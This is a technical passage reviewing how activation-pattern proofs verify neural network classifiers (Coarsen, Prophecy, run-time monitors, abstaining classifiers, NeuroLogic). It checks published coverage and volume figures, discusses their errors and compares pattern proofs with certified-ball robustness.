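The breast cancer test set is small. The exact percentages for label 0 correspond to 35 and 41 out of 43 samples, so Coarsen adds six samples. For label 1, coverage rises from 57 to 67 out of 71. Coarsen's two patterns cover 108 of the 114 test samples. The network's reported accuracy of 95.61% corresponds to 109 correct answers. A verified pattern cannot cover a sample of its class that the network misclassifies, so these two patterns miss at most one of the samples they could cover.

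On MNIST, Coarsen also reaches 99% coverage for the digit 1 with 491 neurons, and 97% for the digit 4 with 506.

Coarsen's result for the digit 1 improves on the 2023 experiments, where the pattern mined at δ = 1 also covered 99% of the test images of a 1, but Marabou found counterexamples inside it. Both patterns come from freeing neurons in a pattern mined at δ = 0.99. Raising δ to 1 frees every neuron on which even one training image disagrees, including some that the proof depends on. Coarsen tests directly whether the proof depends on a neuron, so it can reach similar coverage without admitting a counterexample.

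These figures count only images of the pattern's own class. The tables don't show how many images of other digits follow the coarser patterns. Some might, because a proof guarantees only that the network will label such an image as a 0, even if it shows another digit.

### Errors in the coverage figures

The starting coverage of 72% for the digit 0 is probably wrong. The published figure is 71.51%, but MNIST has 980 test images of a 0, and no whole number of them gives that percentage. The published figures for the mined patterns of 1 and 4 have the same problem.

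The preprint gives 80.51%, 85.11% and 80.24% for mined patterns of the same sizes. These correspond to 789, 966 and 788 images, close to the 2023 paper's counts of 775, 959 and 766. If the preprint is right, Coarsen raises coverage of the digit 0 by 18 percentage points rather than 27. Coarsen's own figures are the same in both versions and match whole numbers of images.

The preprint has a different error. It gives OptAdvPrune's pattern for the digit 0 a coverage of 71.32%, lower than the 80.51% for the mined pattern it came from. This is impossible, because every image that follows the mined pattern also follows the coarser one derived from it. The published paper's main table no longer contains this contradiction, but its appendix still does.

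That appendix is supposed to cover the other seven digits, but most of its numbers are copies. The columns for 2, 3 and 5 repeat the preprint's results for 0, 1 and 4 to the second decimal place, as do the columns for 7, 8 and 9. The digit 6 has some numbers of its own, but the figures for its starting pattern are the same as those for 4.

In the preprint, Geng and colleagues say they chose 0, 1 and 4 because the other digits either timed out or failed verification. The 2023 counterexample for the digit 9 supports this. It follows the pattern mined at δ = 0.99 on the same kind of network, so it also follows every coarser version of that pattern. We therefore disregard the appendix and treat only 0, 1 and 4 as having results.

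### Whole space or balls?

In the preprint, a pattern counts as verified if it satisfies either pattern robustness or augmented robustness, so the MNIST proofs might hold only inside balls around reference images. The published version mentions only pattern robustness, which applies to every input that follows the pattern. But it gives the same pattern sizes and numbers of Coarsen calls as the preprint and does not describe the region Marabou searched on MNIST.

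The failures on the other digits suggest that Marabou searched the whole input space. The preprint points out that augmented robustness can always be achieved with a small enough ball, and in 2023 every query with a radius of 0.05 passed at δ = 0.99. If Geng and colleagues had searched only small balls, seven digits would probably not have timed out or failed. This evidence is indirect, and a statement from Geng and colleagues would settle the question.

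If Coarsen's proofs hold over the whole input space, its three patterns cover 3,044 of the 10,000 MNIST test images, about three times as many as the 959 covered by the 2023 proof for the digit 1. If the proofs hold only inside balls, they probably don't cover most of these images, because images of the same digit tend to be far apart in L∞ distance.

### What the volume estimates measure

Geng and colleagues claim in their abstract that minimal patterns expand the verifiable region "by several orders of magnitude". For the digit 0, they report a 10⁸-fold increase in volume. Nobody can compute the exact volume of a pattern region in 784 dimensions, so they estimate it with a box.

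They first choose an anchor from the training images that follow the pattern. The anchor is the most central of these, meaning the image whose greatest L∞ distance to any of the others is smallest. They then raise and lower each pixel of the anchor separately until the image no longer follows the pattern. This gives an interval for each pixel, and multiplying the lengths of the intervals gives the volume of the box.

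We can test the method on the three-neuron network, where the exact areas are known. Freeing the last two neurons changes the pattern from (1, 0, 0) to (1, \*, \*) and doubles the area from 0.25 to 0.5. The two training points are equally good anchors by the rule above, but they lead to different results.

| Anchor | Box for (1, 0, 0) | Box for (1, \*, \*) | Estimated increase |
|---|---|---|---|
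| (0.6, 0.3) | 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 | 2.6 times |
| (0.7, 0.2) | 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 | 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 | 3.1 times |

Both estimates are too high, and they already differ in two dimensions. The errors can be far larger with 784 pixels, because the method changes only one pixel at a time and never checks the corners of the box, where many pixels change together. For example, suppose a region contains every point whose distances from the anchor, added up over all d dimensions, total at most 1. The box around it has d! times the region's volume, a factor of about 10¹⁹³⁰ for d = 784. Comparing two patterns may cancel much of this error, but only if their regions have similar shapes.

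Geng and colleagues warn that an anchor in a corner of the region would bias the estimate badly. This is hard to avoid on MNIST because most pixels in a digit image are completely black, so any training image lies at the edge of the input space in most dimensions. The best anchor may also change when neurons become free, because more training images then follow the pattern.

Even if we accept the estimates, a factor of 10⁸ in volume is small in 784 dimensions. Lengthening every side of the box by a factor of 10^(8/784), or about 1.024, produces it. Enlarging an L∞ ball from a radius of 0.2 to about 0.205 has the same effect on its volume. Doubling the range of 27 pixels and leaving the rest unchanged would also be enough.

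On the breast cancer data, the reported factor for label 0 is about 58,000 in the preprint, which is smaller than on MNIST. But the dataset has only 30 features, so the average side of the box grows by about 44%, much more than on MNIST. The choice of figure therefore changes which dataset Coarsen seems to have done better on. Test coverage is better evidence than either figure because it counts the kind of inputs that people want to classify.

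### The area of a collision-avoidance advisory

Volume is easier to interpret for ACAS Xu, the aircraft networks with five inputs. Geng and colleagues plot the region where the advice is "weak left" in a head-on encounter, after an advisory of "clear of conflict". Small balls around reference points cover a few scattered squares of the plot, while a mined pattern covers a larger, irregular area.

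In the published version, freeing "just a few neurons" raises the verified share of the "weak left" advisory's region from 21% to 54%. The coarser pattern still leaves nearly half of the region without a proof, even though this network has only 300 neurons and the plot shows a single type of encounter.

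## What does a verified pattern guarantee that a verified ball does not, and the reverse?

A verified pattern guarantees that every input that follows it gets the class's label, however far the input lies from the training data. Coarsen's patterns cover at least 97% of the MNIST test images for each of three digits, while balls around the training images cover no test images. But a verified pattern guarantees nothing about an input that breaks it, even if a person could not tell that input apart from a covered image. A verified ball guarantees that no small change to one particular input alters the network's label.

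### Neither region contains the other

In the three-neuron network, the largest ball around the training point (0.6, 0.3) in which every point has the label A has a radius just under 0.175. The verified pattern (1, \*, \*) covers every point with x₁ > x₂.

| Input | Network's label | In the ball? | Follows (1, \*, \*)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.43, 0.47) | A | yes | no |
| (0.90, 0.80) | A | no | yes |
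| (0.50, 0.49) | A | no | yes |
| (0.46, 0.53) | B | no | no |

The ball crosses the diagonal, where h₁ switches off, so its proof has to cover points on both sides, whereas the pattern proof covers only one side.

The last two points in the table are only 0.04 apart but get different labels. The worst change to (0.50, 0.49) lowers x₁ and raises x₂ by the same amount r, which gives a score of 0.12 − 4r once x₂ exceeds x₁. The label therefore changes at r = 0.03. The pattern proof is still correct, because (0.46, 0.53) doesn't follow the pattern.

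The same thing happens on MNIST. According to Geng and colleagues, the training image of a "1" in their main example follows the pattern for 1, but the adversarial example 0.2 away, which the network labels 8, does not. Verifying the whole pattern therefore does not reveal this adversarial example.

A pattern proof could provide a radius if the verifier also computed the smallest gap between the correct class's score and the others. On (1, \*, \*), the score for A is always above 0.1 and can change by at most four times the L∞ distance moved, so changes of up to 0.025 cannot alter the classification of any point that follows the pattern. Geng and colleagues report whether the gap is positive, but not its size. For the digit 1, any radius that holds for the whole pattern must be below 0.2, because of that adversarial 8.

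### What "robust at 0.3 inside the pattern" means

Geng and colleagues report that six of their seven MNIST reference images are robust at ε = 0.3 when they consider only images in the ball that also follow the class pattern, and they call this an order of magnitude better than before. The ball may still contain adversarial examples that break the pattern.

In the three-neuron network, the ball of radius 0.3 around (0.6, 0.3) is a square of area 0.36. One eighth of it lies above the diagonal, and that eighth contains every point in the ball with the label B, such as (0.3, 0.6). Requiring inputs to follow (1, \*, \*) excludes these points and makes the network "robust at 0.3". The network is then also "robust" at 0.5, at 1 and at any other radius, because the pattern is verified over the whole input space, so stating a radius adds no information. The ordinary certified radius, which doesn't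 require inputs to follow the pattern, is still just under 0.175.

All seven MNIST images have an adversarial example within 0.05, so their ordinary certified radius is below 0.05, even though six of them pass at 0.3 when the check covers only inputs that match the pattern. Certified training has produced a network with proofs over the whole ball at 0.3 for about 93% of MNIST test images. Comparing the two 0.3 figures directly would make a fragile network look as robust as one that resists changes of that size.

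Geng and colleagues note that a tenfold increase in radius on CIFAR-10 makes the input space 10³⁰⁷² times bigger, but that is the ratio of the volumes of two complete balls, not of the parts of them that follow the pattern.

They leave these adversarial examples out on purpose, writing that adding the pattern "focuses on the verification of valid test inputs instead of adversarial examples". This is a reasonable aim if we want to know how a network handles ordinary, unaltered handwriting, but it depends on the pattern separating valid inputs from invalid ones, which it does only roughly. With δ = 0.99, about 22% of genuine test images don't match the pattern of their own digit, and a 9 altered by 0.05 per pixel is still easy to read. The pattern excludes images that the network processes in an unusual way, including some that a person would still consider valid.

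### A classifier that may abstain

For each new image, a program can run the network once and compare the neurons' states with the verified pattern for the predicted label. If the image follows the pattern, the program returns the label. Otherwise it abstains, perhaps passing the image to a person. This check takes far less computation than certifying a ball around each new image.

Once the program has run the network on an image, the pattern proof adds little. It guarantees that an image that follows the pattern for 1 gets the label 1, but the run has already produced that label. A certified ball adds information about how the network would have labeled slightly different images, which the run does not provide. The pattern proof is more useful before deployment, when it supports a general statement about images that nobody has seen yet.

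Small perturbations can force such a program to abstain. Moving (0.50, 0.49) by 0.01 in each coordinate gives (0.49, 0.50). The network still labels this point A, but h₁ is now inactive, so the program abstains. The mined pattern for the digit 1 fixes 745 neurons, and an attacker needs to flip only one of them to force an abstention. Neither pattern robustness nor augmented robustness limits how small a change can do so. This may not matter when a clerk can read a rejected cheque, but a car moving at speed must still act when its program abstains.

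The published proofs also do not rule out outcomes worse than abstention. A perturbed image might break the pattern of its own class and follow the verified pattern of another, and the program would then return a wrong label backed by a proof. Non-ambiguity does not prevent this, because it guarantees only that no single image follows two patterns. Two nearly identical images could still follow different ones.

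To rule this out, the pattern regions must be some distance apart. One way to separate them is to add a neuron k = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 0.5) to the three-neuron network, without letting it affect the score. If h₂ and k are both active, x₂ exceeds x₁ by more than 0.5 and the label is always B. The program now returns A when x₁ is larger and B when x₂ is larger by more than 0.5. It abstains on the 37.5% of the square in between. Getting from one accepted region to the other takes a change of at least 0.25 in some coordinate. Any smaller perturbation of an accepted point can cause abstention but never the other label, whereas the plain network's label changes within 0.03 of (0.50, 0.49).

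For a network that recognises digits, a verifier could search the ball around a reference image for an input that follows any other digit's pattern. If the verifier proved that no such input exists, and the pattern for the image's own digit were verified, the program would return either the right label or no label for every input in the ball. Geng and colleagues do not report this test.

### Certified classifiers that reject

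In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes*, Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2022) train classifiers with this guarantee by adding extra "abstain" outputs. The verifier must prove that on every input in the ball, either the correct label or an abstain output has the highest score. They find that simply adding several abstain outputs can make the network degenerate, so they change the training to make the network use all of them.

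Like a pattern check, such a classifier can reject perturbed inputs, but its guarantee covers every input in the ball. Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Playing it Safe*, also train the classifier and its region of abstention together, but they evaluate their method with attacks. It is meant for applications where abstaining is less harmful than a wrong answer. Patterns have the practical advantage of needing no special training, since they can be mined from a network that is already trained.

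Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that letting a classifier abstain only doubles the radius at which it can be robust, if we ignore computing time. He calls a classifier with a reject option robust at x if it labels x correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every input within ε of x. Rejecting x counts as an error, so a classifier cannot succeed by rejecting everything.

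Suppose we have such a classifier and want one that always answers. Given a perturbed input within ε/2 of x, we proceed as follows:

1. If the classifier accepts the perturbed input, we return its label.
2. If it rejects the input, we search within ε/2 for any input that it accepts. At least one exists, because x itself is close enough.
3. We return the label of the input we found. It lies within ε/2 + ε/2 = ε of x, so the classifier must have labelled it correctly.

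The new classifier is therefore robust at ε/2 without abstaining. In the example with k, abstention protects accepted points up to 0.25, so this search protects them up to 0.125. But the search is very slow on a large network, so Tramèr presents the result as a check on claims rather than as a method.

He also proves the converse. If a classifier is robust at ε/2, rejecting every input that has a different label somewhere within ε/2 protects it at ε. A certifier can do this approximately by rejecting whatever it fails to certify. With this rule, the network with proofs at 0.3 for 93% of MNIST test images would be guaranteed not to give a wrong label to any input within 0.6 of those images. Requiring one label throughout a plain ball of radius 0.6 would make no sense, since the ball contains the blank grey image, but a classifier that may abstain can reject that image.

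Published results for certified methods on CIFAR-10 closely fit the factor of two. Tramèr compares certified classifiers that must label every input with certified classifiers that may reject inputs, using twice the radius for those that may reject. Accuracy is 39% without rejection at 4/255 and 37% with rejection at 8/255. At double those radii, the accuracies are 33% and 32%. He adds that this comparison is less informative for certified methods than for others, because unlimited computing time would let us certify more.

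Every program that abstains also gives up some ordinary accuracy. *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* (2021) proves a trade-off between performance and robustness however the designer chooses the abstention region. With patterns mined at δ = 0.99, 22% of MNIST test images break their own pattern, and Tramèr's definition counts them as errors even before any attack. Coarsen reduces this share to between 1% and 3% for the digits 0, 1 and 4.

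### The attack test on VGG-19

In the follow-up paper, Geng and colleagues test patterns as a defence on VGG-19, a large network for classifying photographs. They mine patterns for five classes from the 8,192 neurons in its fully connected layers, leaving out the convolutional layers. No verifier can handle a network this large, so the patterns are unverified.

Geng and colleagues selected images that the network classifies correctly and that follow their class pattern. For each image, they generated 100 adversarial examples with projected gradient descent, which adjusts the pixels step by step to increase the network's error, and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for a very small change that alters the label. Every adversarial example broke the pattern. This was true of both the mined patterns and the coarser ones from their faster methods. They conclude that patterns can already serve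 as an empirical certificate or a defence.

The attacks, however, were designed only to change the label, with no incentive to keep the fixed neurons in the states the pattern requires. The mined patterns for these classes fix between 691 and 1,978 neurons, and an image is rejected if even one of them flips, so an attack that ignores the pattern will probably violate it by accident. Random noise of the same size might violate it too, but Geng and colleagues do not report testing this or give the size of the perturbations.

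The test also seems to compare each adversarial example with the pattern of its original class. That comparison is right for finding counterexamples to pattern robustness, but a program in use has only the class the network predicts. If an attack makes the network mistake a Labrador for a turtle, the program would check the image against the turtle pattern, which the image might match even if it breaks the Labrador pattern.

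Finally, the selected images are the easy cases. On average, the patterns cover only about 40% of the training images in their classes, so the check would also reject most genuine images. Even if no attack could defeat it, its robust accuracy under Tramèr's definition would be roughly 40% or lower on these classes.

Detectors that stop attacks designed without them in mind often fail against attacks designed to evade them. Tramèr used his theorem to work out how robust a classifier each of 14 published detection methods implied, and 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any yet built. The robust accuracy claimed for one detector, 75% on CIFAR-10 at an L2 distance of 2.9, implies a classifier with 75% at 1.45, where the best available reached 30%. Tramèr's main explanation is that most of these papers tried a fixed set of attacks and concluded that the detector would stop all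 attacks. Later researchers broke many of the detectors with attacks designed to fool the network and the detector together. He also mentions that many of the detectors were simple statistical tests on a network's internal features, a description that fits activation patterns quite well.

The test gives little evidence that the VGG-19 patterns would withstand an attack, though this history does not prove that they would fail. A serious attack would optimize images both to change the label and to follow the new label's pattern. Verifying a pattern rules out images that follow it but get another class's label. It does not rule out images altered to follow another class's pattern and get that class's label. On VGG-19, both remain possible.

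### When the meaning changes and the answer does not

So far the danger has been a network that changes its answer when it shouldn't, but a network can also fail to change its answer when it should. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) distinguishes the two failures using an oracle, such as a person looking at the image. A perturbation-based adversarial example changes the network's answer but not the oracle's, while an invariance-based one changes only the oracle's.

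A proof of robustness does not protect against invariance-based adversarial examples. If someone can change an image of a 3 into a 5 without leaving a verified ball, the proof guarantees that the network will classify the 5 as a 3.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, 2020) tested whether this happens on MNIST. For each test image, their program finds the closest training image of a different digit, allowing for small shifts and rotations. It then uses that training image as a guide for altering the test image within the allowed distance. One of the researchers also edited 50 images by hand. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. An image's meaning counted as changed if at least 70% agreed on a new label.

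| Radius | Program's images with a new meaning | Hand-edited images with a new meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

A ball with a radius above 0.5 contains the blank grey image, so its images cannot all keep the original's meaning, and these results lower that limit on the radius considerably. At a radius of 0.4, an editor can dim an existing stroke from 1 to 0.6 and draw a new one at 0.4, which makes the two nearly equally bright.

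Tramèr and colleagues then tried a network with a certified accuracy of 87% at radius 0.4. It gave the original label on 96% of the program's 100 images, about as expected from its proof. It agreed with the people on only 63% of those images, and on only 12% of the hand-edited ones. The proof was mathematically correct, but it guaranteed that the label would stay the same, which was the wrong property for images that people labeled differently from the original.

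Training for robustness can make this failure more common. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reports that networks trained to be robust in norm balls are more vulnerable to invariance-based examples than ordinary networks. In the 2020 experiments, an ordinary network agreed with people on 33% of the images whose meaning had changed at radius 0.3, while a network adversarially trained at that radius agreed on none.

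A better measure of distance would help, but Tramèr and colleagues show that constructing a perfect one is as hard as building a perfect classifier. They argue that if every image of a digit were closer to all other images of that digit than to any image of a different digit, we could classify perfectly by copying the label of the nearest example.

A verified pattern, like a verified ball, can guarantee the wrong label for some images. The proof for the digit 1 guarantees the label 1 for every image that follows the pattern, including any that a person would call a 7. We can limit this risk for a ball by choosing a radius so small that edits within it rarely change which digit a person sees. A pattern doesn't limit how much the pixels change, so two images that follow it may differ completely. Requiring images to also lie within a small ball restores the limit, but the guarantee then loses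 most of its coverage of unseen images.

There is some reason to think such images exist. Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier findings that, in networks without robust training, images with different meanings can produce nearly the same values in a hidden layer. If two images produce identical values in one layer, all later neurons are in identical states too, so a pattern can separate the images only through neurons in earlier layers. Coarsen's MNIST patterns leave more than half of the network's 1,024 neurons free, and free neurons cannot separate images.

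The test images cannot rule out a 7 inside the verified pattern for 1, and Geng and colleagues do not report searching for one. No test image of another digit follows the pattern for 1 mined at δ = 0.99, but the images that defeated the certified network were not in the test set either. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that even an infinitely large MNIST might not contain those images, because its digits are all centred, upright and cleanly drawn.

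## What else has been built on activation patterns, and does it reach large networks?

Researchers also use activation patterns to break hard proofs into easier ones, to warn people when a network is probably wrong, and to summarise a network as logical rules. So far, the proofs cover networks with at most a few thousand neurons. On larger networks, including a small language model, researchers have counted how often patterns hold on test data but have not proved that they hold for any other inputs.

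### How Prophecy finds patterns

Prophecy, which Gopinath and colleagues introduced in 2019, starts from a condition on the output, such as "the network predicts 1", and searches for patterns that guarantee it. An input property fixes neurons from the first layer up to some later layer without gaps, so the region of inputs it describes is convex. A layer property fixes neurons in a single layer, so its region may combine many convex pieces. The support of a pattern is the number of examples in a dataset that follow it.

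To find an input property, Prophecy records the full pattern of one example. It frees the whole last layer and uses a verifier to check whether the condition still holds throughout the region. It repeats this one layer at a time, moving backward, until the verifier finds a counterexample. It then restores the layer it just freed and tries freeing that layer's neurons one at a time. A network with n layers of m neurons needs at most n + m verifier calls. For ten layers of ten neurons, that is 20 calls, while Coarsen could need 100. However, every neuron in the earlier layers stays fixed, which keeps the region small.

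Prophecy finds layer properties by running the network on many examples, recording which neurons in one layer are active on each, and training a decision tree on these records. The tree classifies an example through a series of yes-or-no tests, each checking whether a particular neuron is active, so each path from the first test to a final answer is an activation pattern. Prophecy discards any path that leads to examples with different labels, sorts the rest by support and passes them to the verifier.

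Gopinath and colleagues illustrate this with five points and a layer of two neurons, ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₁ + x₂). The points (0, −1) and (1, −1) activate only the first neuron, and the network labels both 1. The point (0, 1) activates only the second neuron and gets the other label. The points (1, 0) and (4, 3) activate both neurons but get different labels, so Prophecy discards that path. For label 1, this leaves the pattern in which only the first neuron is active, with a support of two. It is easy to prove that this pattern implies label 1, because label 1 then has the score 0.5(x₁ − x₂), which is positive when the first neuron is active, and the other label has the negative of that score.

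The mining rule for class patterns uses examples of only one class and fixes every neuron on which they agree. A decision tree compares the classes and tests only neurons that help to tell them apart. Its patterns can therefore fix far fewer neurons, but one class may need hundreds of patterns.

If the verifier finds a counterexample to a layer property, Prophecy makes the pattern more specific. It first fixes every neuron in the layer that has the same state on all the supporting examples, so the pattern still covers all of them. If verification fails again, it fixes every neuron in the layer to its state on one supporting example. If that also fails, Prophecy discards the pattern.

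### Results on ACAS Xu and MNIST

Gopinath and colleagues applied this method to one of the ACAS Xu networks, using 384,221 inputs with known labels. One pattern in the fifth of the six layers predicts "clear of conflict" and has a support of 109,417 (109,147 in one table), or 28% of the inputs. The verifier Reluplex, Marabou's predecessor, proved a finer version of this pattern, which fixes 48 of the layer's 50 neurons, within five minutes. The paper does not give the finer version's support.

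They also split the layer property's region into input properties by adding the states of all earlier neurons. They proved 3,600 of these input properties, which together cover only 5,532 inputs. That is about 1.5 inputs per property, so the properties are nearly as narrow as full patterns on MNIST.

The layer pattern was more useful as a step in another proof. To prove that every input in some region A gets the advice "clear of conflict", a verifier can first prove that every input in A follows the pattern, which involves only the first five layers. It can then prove that every input that follows the pattern gets that advice. For one such rule, the two proofs took two and five minutes, while a direct proof took 31 minutes.

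For another rule, a direct proof had not finished after 12 hours. The pattern covered only part of the region, so Gopinath and colleagues split the region into pieces and ran many proofs in parallel. The first batch took an hour, and the longest job in the second took two hours and ten minutes. This proved the rule, though the total computing time may have been much greater.

In these proofs, the specification is the rule about aircraft. The pattern only makes that rule easier to prove, so nobody has to decide whether the pattern describes the right inputs.

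People can also derive new rules from patterns and then check them. Gopinath and colleagues used a pattern in the second layer to work out that the speeds of the two aircraft do not affect the advice when the intruder is directly behind, at a certain large distance and heading. Experts on the system confirmed that this rule was valid and new.

The MNIST network has only 100 neurons. Half of the 22 input properties have a support of 19 or less out of 60,000 training images, although the largest support is 3,904. All eight layer properties have a support above 3,000. Two of these figures, 19,962 for a pattern that predicts 0 and 18,735 for one that predicts 1, look wrong because MNIST has only about 6,000 training images of each digit. If both patterns were valid, the network would be labelling far too many images 0 or 1.

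An input property can also be derived from a misclassified input. Gopinath and colleagues took an image of a 1 that the network classifies as a 2 and used its activation pattern to find a box of images that the network misclassifies in the same way. They suggest using such images to understand the error and retrain the network.

They also tried patterns without proofs on a larger MNIST network with eight hidden layers. If an image followed a reliable enough pattern in an early layer, the program returned that pattern's label and skipped the remaining layers. This cut the running time by 22%, but accuracy fell from 99.43% to 99.03%, which means about 70% more errors.

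### What the 2025 version proves

*Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) presents an automated version of the tool that uses Marabou. Its rules can also compare a neuron's value with a threshold, not just check whether the neuron is active.

Prophecy's proofs cover fewer inputs than its rules do. Prophecy takes the training examples that follow a rule and finds the smallest and largest value of every input and of every neuron in the chosen layer. Marabou then looks for counterexamples only within these ranges. The proof therefore does not apply to a new image that follows the rule but lies outside the ranges, for example because it has a grey speck where all of those training images are black.

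If the first search does not produce a proof, Prophecy narrows the layer's values to those of a single example, and then narrows the input to that example. The last step always succeeds because it only confirms the label of one image. So a report that Prophecy "proved" a rule means little unless we know which step succeeded.

On MNIST, a rule for the digit 5 passed at the first step in 15 seconds, and it covers about 78% of the test images of a 5. However, there was little to prove, because the rule is about the last layer, whose ten neurons appear to be the scores for the ten digits. It requires the value for 5 to be above 2,202.6 and the values for eight of the other digits to be below 1,800, so it already assumes that 5 scores higher than those eight. The only thing left to check is whether 5 also scores higher than 9, whose value can be as high as 2,664. Gopinath and colleagues had warned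 in 2019 about choosing a layer too close to the output, as this rule does.

A rule for the digit 2 was a harder test. It fixes 15 of the 32 neurons in the previous layer and covers about 18% of the test images of a 2. Marabou ruled out six of the nine wrong labels within the ranges but timed out on the other three.

The paper also applies Prophecy to a network that predicts the noise made by an aerofoil. The natural condition is that each prediction lies within 0.192 of the true value. Gopinath and colleagues could not use Marabou to prove this for a whole region, because they did not know the true values for unseen inputs. They used a weaker condition instead, that predictions stay within the range of outputs for the supporting training examples, plus a margin of 0.192 on each side.

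### A first trial on a vision-language model

CLIP, a vision-language model, picks the caption that best matches an image. Gopinath and colleagues used it to sort 5,173 pictures into cars and trucks, with 98% accuracy. They then used Prophecy to look for rules, based on the 263,168 values in one layer, that separate CLIP's 97 mistakes from 400 of its correct answers. They did not try to prove these rules.

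CLIP correctly classified every training picture that follows the main rule for correct answers, but only 67.0% of the test pictures that follow it. The reported percentages imply that its accuracy on the whole test set was about the same, at 67.1% (100 correct answers and 49 mistakes). Test pictures that follow the rule were therefore no more likely to be classified correctly than test pictures in general.

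The main rule for mistakes did little better. It flagged 11 test pictures, four of which were among CLIP's 49 mistakes. In a second experiment, with separate rules for cars and trucks, the two main rules for mistakes also caught four in total. With 263,168 values to choose from and only 348 training pictures, a decision tree can easily find thresholds that separate the training pictures by chance. These results give little support to Gopinath and colleagues' view that the rules show potential.

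### Warnings while a network is in use

A run-time monitor checks a network's neurons during use and warns users about unusual inputs. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka proposed one in 2019 that stores the activation patterns of training examples. It warns if a new input's pattern differs from every stored pattern for the predicted class on more than a set number of neurons. Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling proposed one in 2020 that stores ranges of neuron values.

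In the three-neuron network, both training points labelled A have the pattern (1, 0, 0). The test point (0.9, 0.2) has the pattern (1, 0, 1), so a monitor that required an exact match would give a warning, but one that allowed a single difference would not. The second monitor would still give a warning for (0.49, 0.50), which the network also labels A, because its pattern (0, 1, 0) differs from (1, 0, 0) on two neurons. A monitor for a real network has to allow some differences, because images rarely share a full pattern.

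Allowing one difference from (1, 0, 0) means accepting every input that follows (\*, 0, 0), (1, \*, 0) or (1, 0, \*). All three patterns passed verification earlier, which proves that every input this small monitor accepts as an A really gets that label. Such a proof is much harder on a large network. With 1,024 neurons, allowing two differences gives 523,776 such patterns around each stored one, and the proof would have to cover them all.

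A monitor that gives too many warnings is of little use, and the class patterns for MNIST suggest that the number of warnings depends heavily on δ. A monitor that warned about every image that did not follow its own digit's pattern would flag about 3% of test images at δ = 1 and 22% at δ = 0.99. Networks usually misclassify only a few per cent of MNIST images, so most of the warnings at δ = 0.99 would be false alarms.

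Prophecy's monitor uses rules from several layers for both correct answers and mistakes. It reports "correct" if a new input matches more rules for correct answers, "incorrect" if it matches more rules for mistakes, and "uncertain" if there is a tie. Using the decision trees directly, instead of searching a list of rules, cut the running time by about 70% on average.

The 2025 paper gives test results for one rule that flags mistakes on MNIST. The rule caught 30% of the network's mistakes, and 80% of the images it flagged were misclassified. These results are much better than those on CLIP, but a monitor using only this rule would miss most mistakes.

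### Patterns in VGG-19

Geng and colleagues also coarsened the patterns they had mined for VGG-19's 8,192 fully connected neurons, using two methods that need no verifier. One is OptAdvPrune, and the other selects neurons using gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each neuron. The table shows how many neurons each pattern fixes, with its test coverage in brackets.

| Class | Mined pattern | OptAdvPrune | Gradient method |
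|---|---|---|---|
| Box turtle | 1,978 (39%) | 1,863 (39%) | 611 (53%) |
| Labrador retriever | 691 (40%) | 661 (41%) | 572 (87%) |
| Acorn squash | 1,003 (29%) | 823 (26%) | 301 (52%) |
| Confectionery | 878 (34%) | 845 (23%) | 256 (44%) |
| Stone wall | 971 (32%) | 865 (40%) | 260 (55%) |

Two of OptAdvPrune's coverage figures must be wrong. Its patterns for acorn squash and confectionery are listed as covering fewer images than the mined patterns they came from, which is impossible because its patterns are coarser.

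The mined patterns fix between 8% and 24% of these neurons, compared with about 70% of all neurons in the MNIST network, yet they cover far fewer test images. The lower coverage is not surprising, because photographs of a Labrador vary much more than handwritten digits.

The gradient method's higher coverage is hard to interpret without a proof. Freeing every neuron always raises coverage to 100%, but inputs from every class then match the pattern. On MNIST, Coarsen prevents this by calling a verifier, but no verifier can handle VGG-19, and the attack test is only a partial substitute.

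Geng and colleagues also offer visual evidence from Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of an image that most affect the score for a class. When they removed the fully connected neurons outside a pattern, the highlighted areas hardly changed. Using another class's pattern highlighted different areas. They take this as support for pattern robustness and non-ambiguity. This suggests that the patterns contain neurons that matter for these images, but a set of heat maps cannot rule out a counterexample elsewhere in the pattern region.

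### Logical rules from a language model

Geng, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *NEUROLOGIC*, extend class patterns to transformers, the type of network behind current language models. They choose a threshold t for each neuron and class, and measure how well it separates the class from the others:

purity = share of the class with values of at least t + share of the other classes with values below t.

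Purity ranges from 1, for a neuron that doesn't help separate the class, to 2, for one that separates it perfectly. NeuroLogic keeps the neurons with the highest purity for each class. It records which of them reach their thresholds on each training example and uses a decision tree to turn these records into short rules. A rule might assign a text to "sadness" if neurons a and b reach their thresholds and neuron c does not.

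The main test used DistilBERT, a language model with six layers and about 66 million parameters, trained to label tweets as angry, joyful, optimistic or sad. Rules from the first layer classified 39% of test tweets correctly. Accuracy rose with each layer, and rules from the last layer reached 80.58%, almost the same as the model's own 80.59%. The last layer needed 114 rules for the four emotions, and each rule had about four to six conditions.

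The rules and the model are equally accurate, but they may still give different answers. Each is wrong on about 19% of the tweets, so if they were wrong on different tweets, they would disagree on about 39%. On four small benchmarks, where the paper measures agreement directly, the rules matched the network on 90% to 93% of examples. DistilBERT's last layer may also have given good results partly because it is close to the output, since the rules from the third layer reached only 63%.

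To find out what the neurons respond to, Geng and colleagues masked words and checked whether a rule still applied. In the first layer, the main rule for sadness depended mostly on common words such as "the" and "of", while in the last layer it depended on words such as "sad", "lost" and "depression". Knowing the words makes a rule easier to judge than a list of 745 neuron states does. But the rules describe how the model behaved on particular tweets and do not guarantee its answer on others.

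### Activation functions without an off state

NeuroLogic needs thresholds partly because many language models do not use ReLU neurons. DistilBERT, for example, uses the activation function GELU(z) = z · Φ(z), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The output is close to z for large positive z and close to zero for very negative z, with a smooth curve in between. At z = −1, GELU outputs about −0.16, while a ReLU outputs exactly zero.

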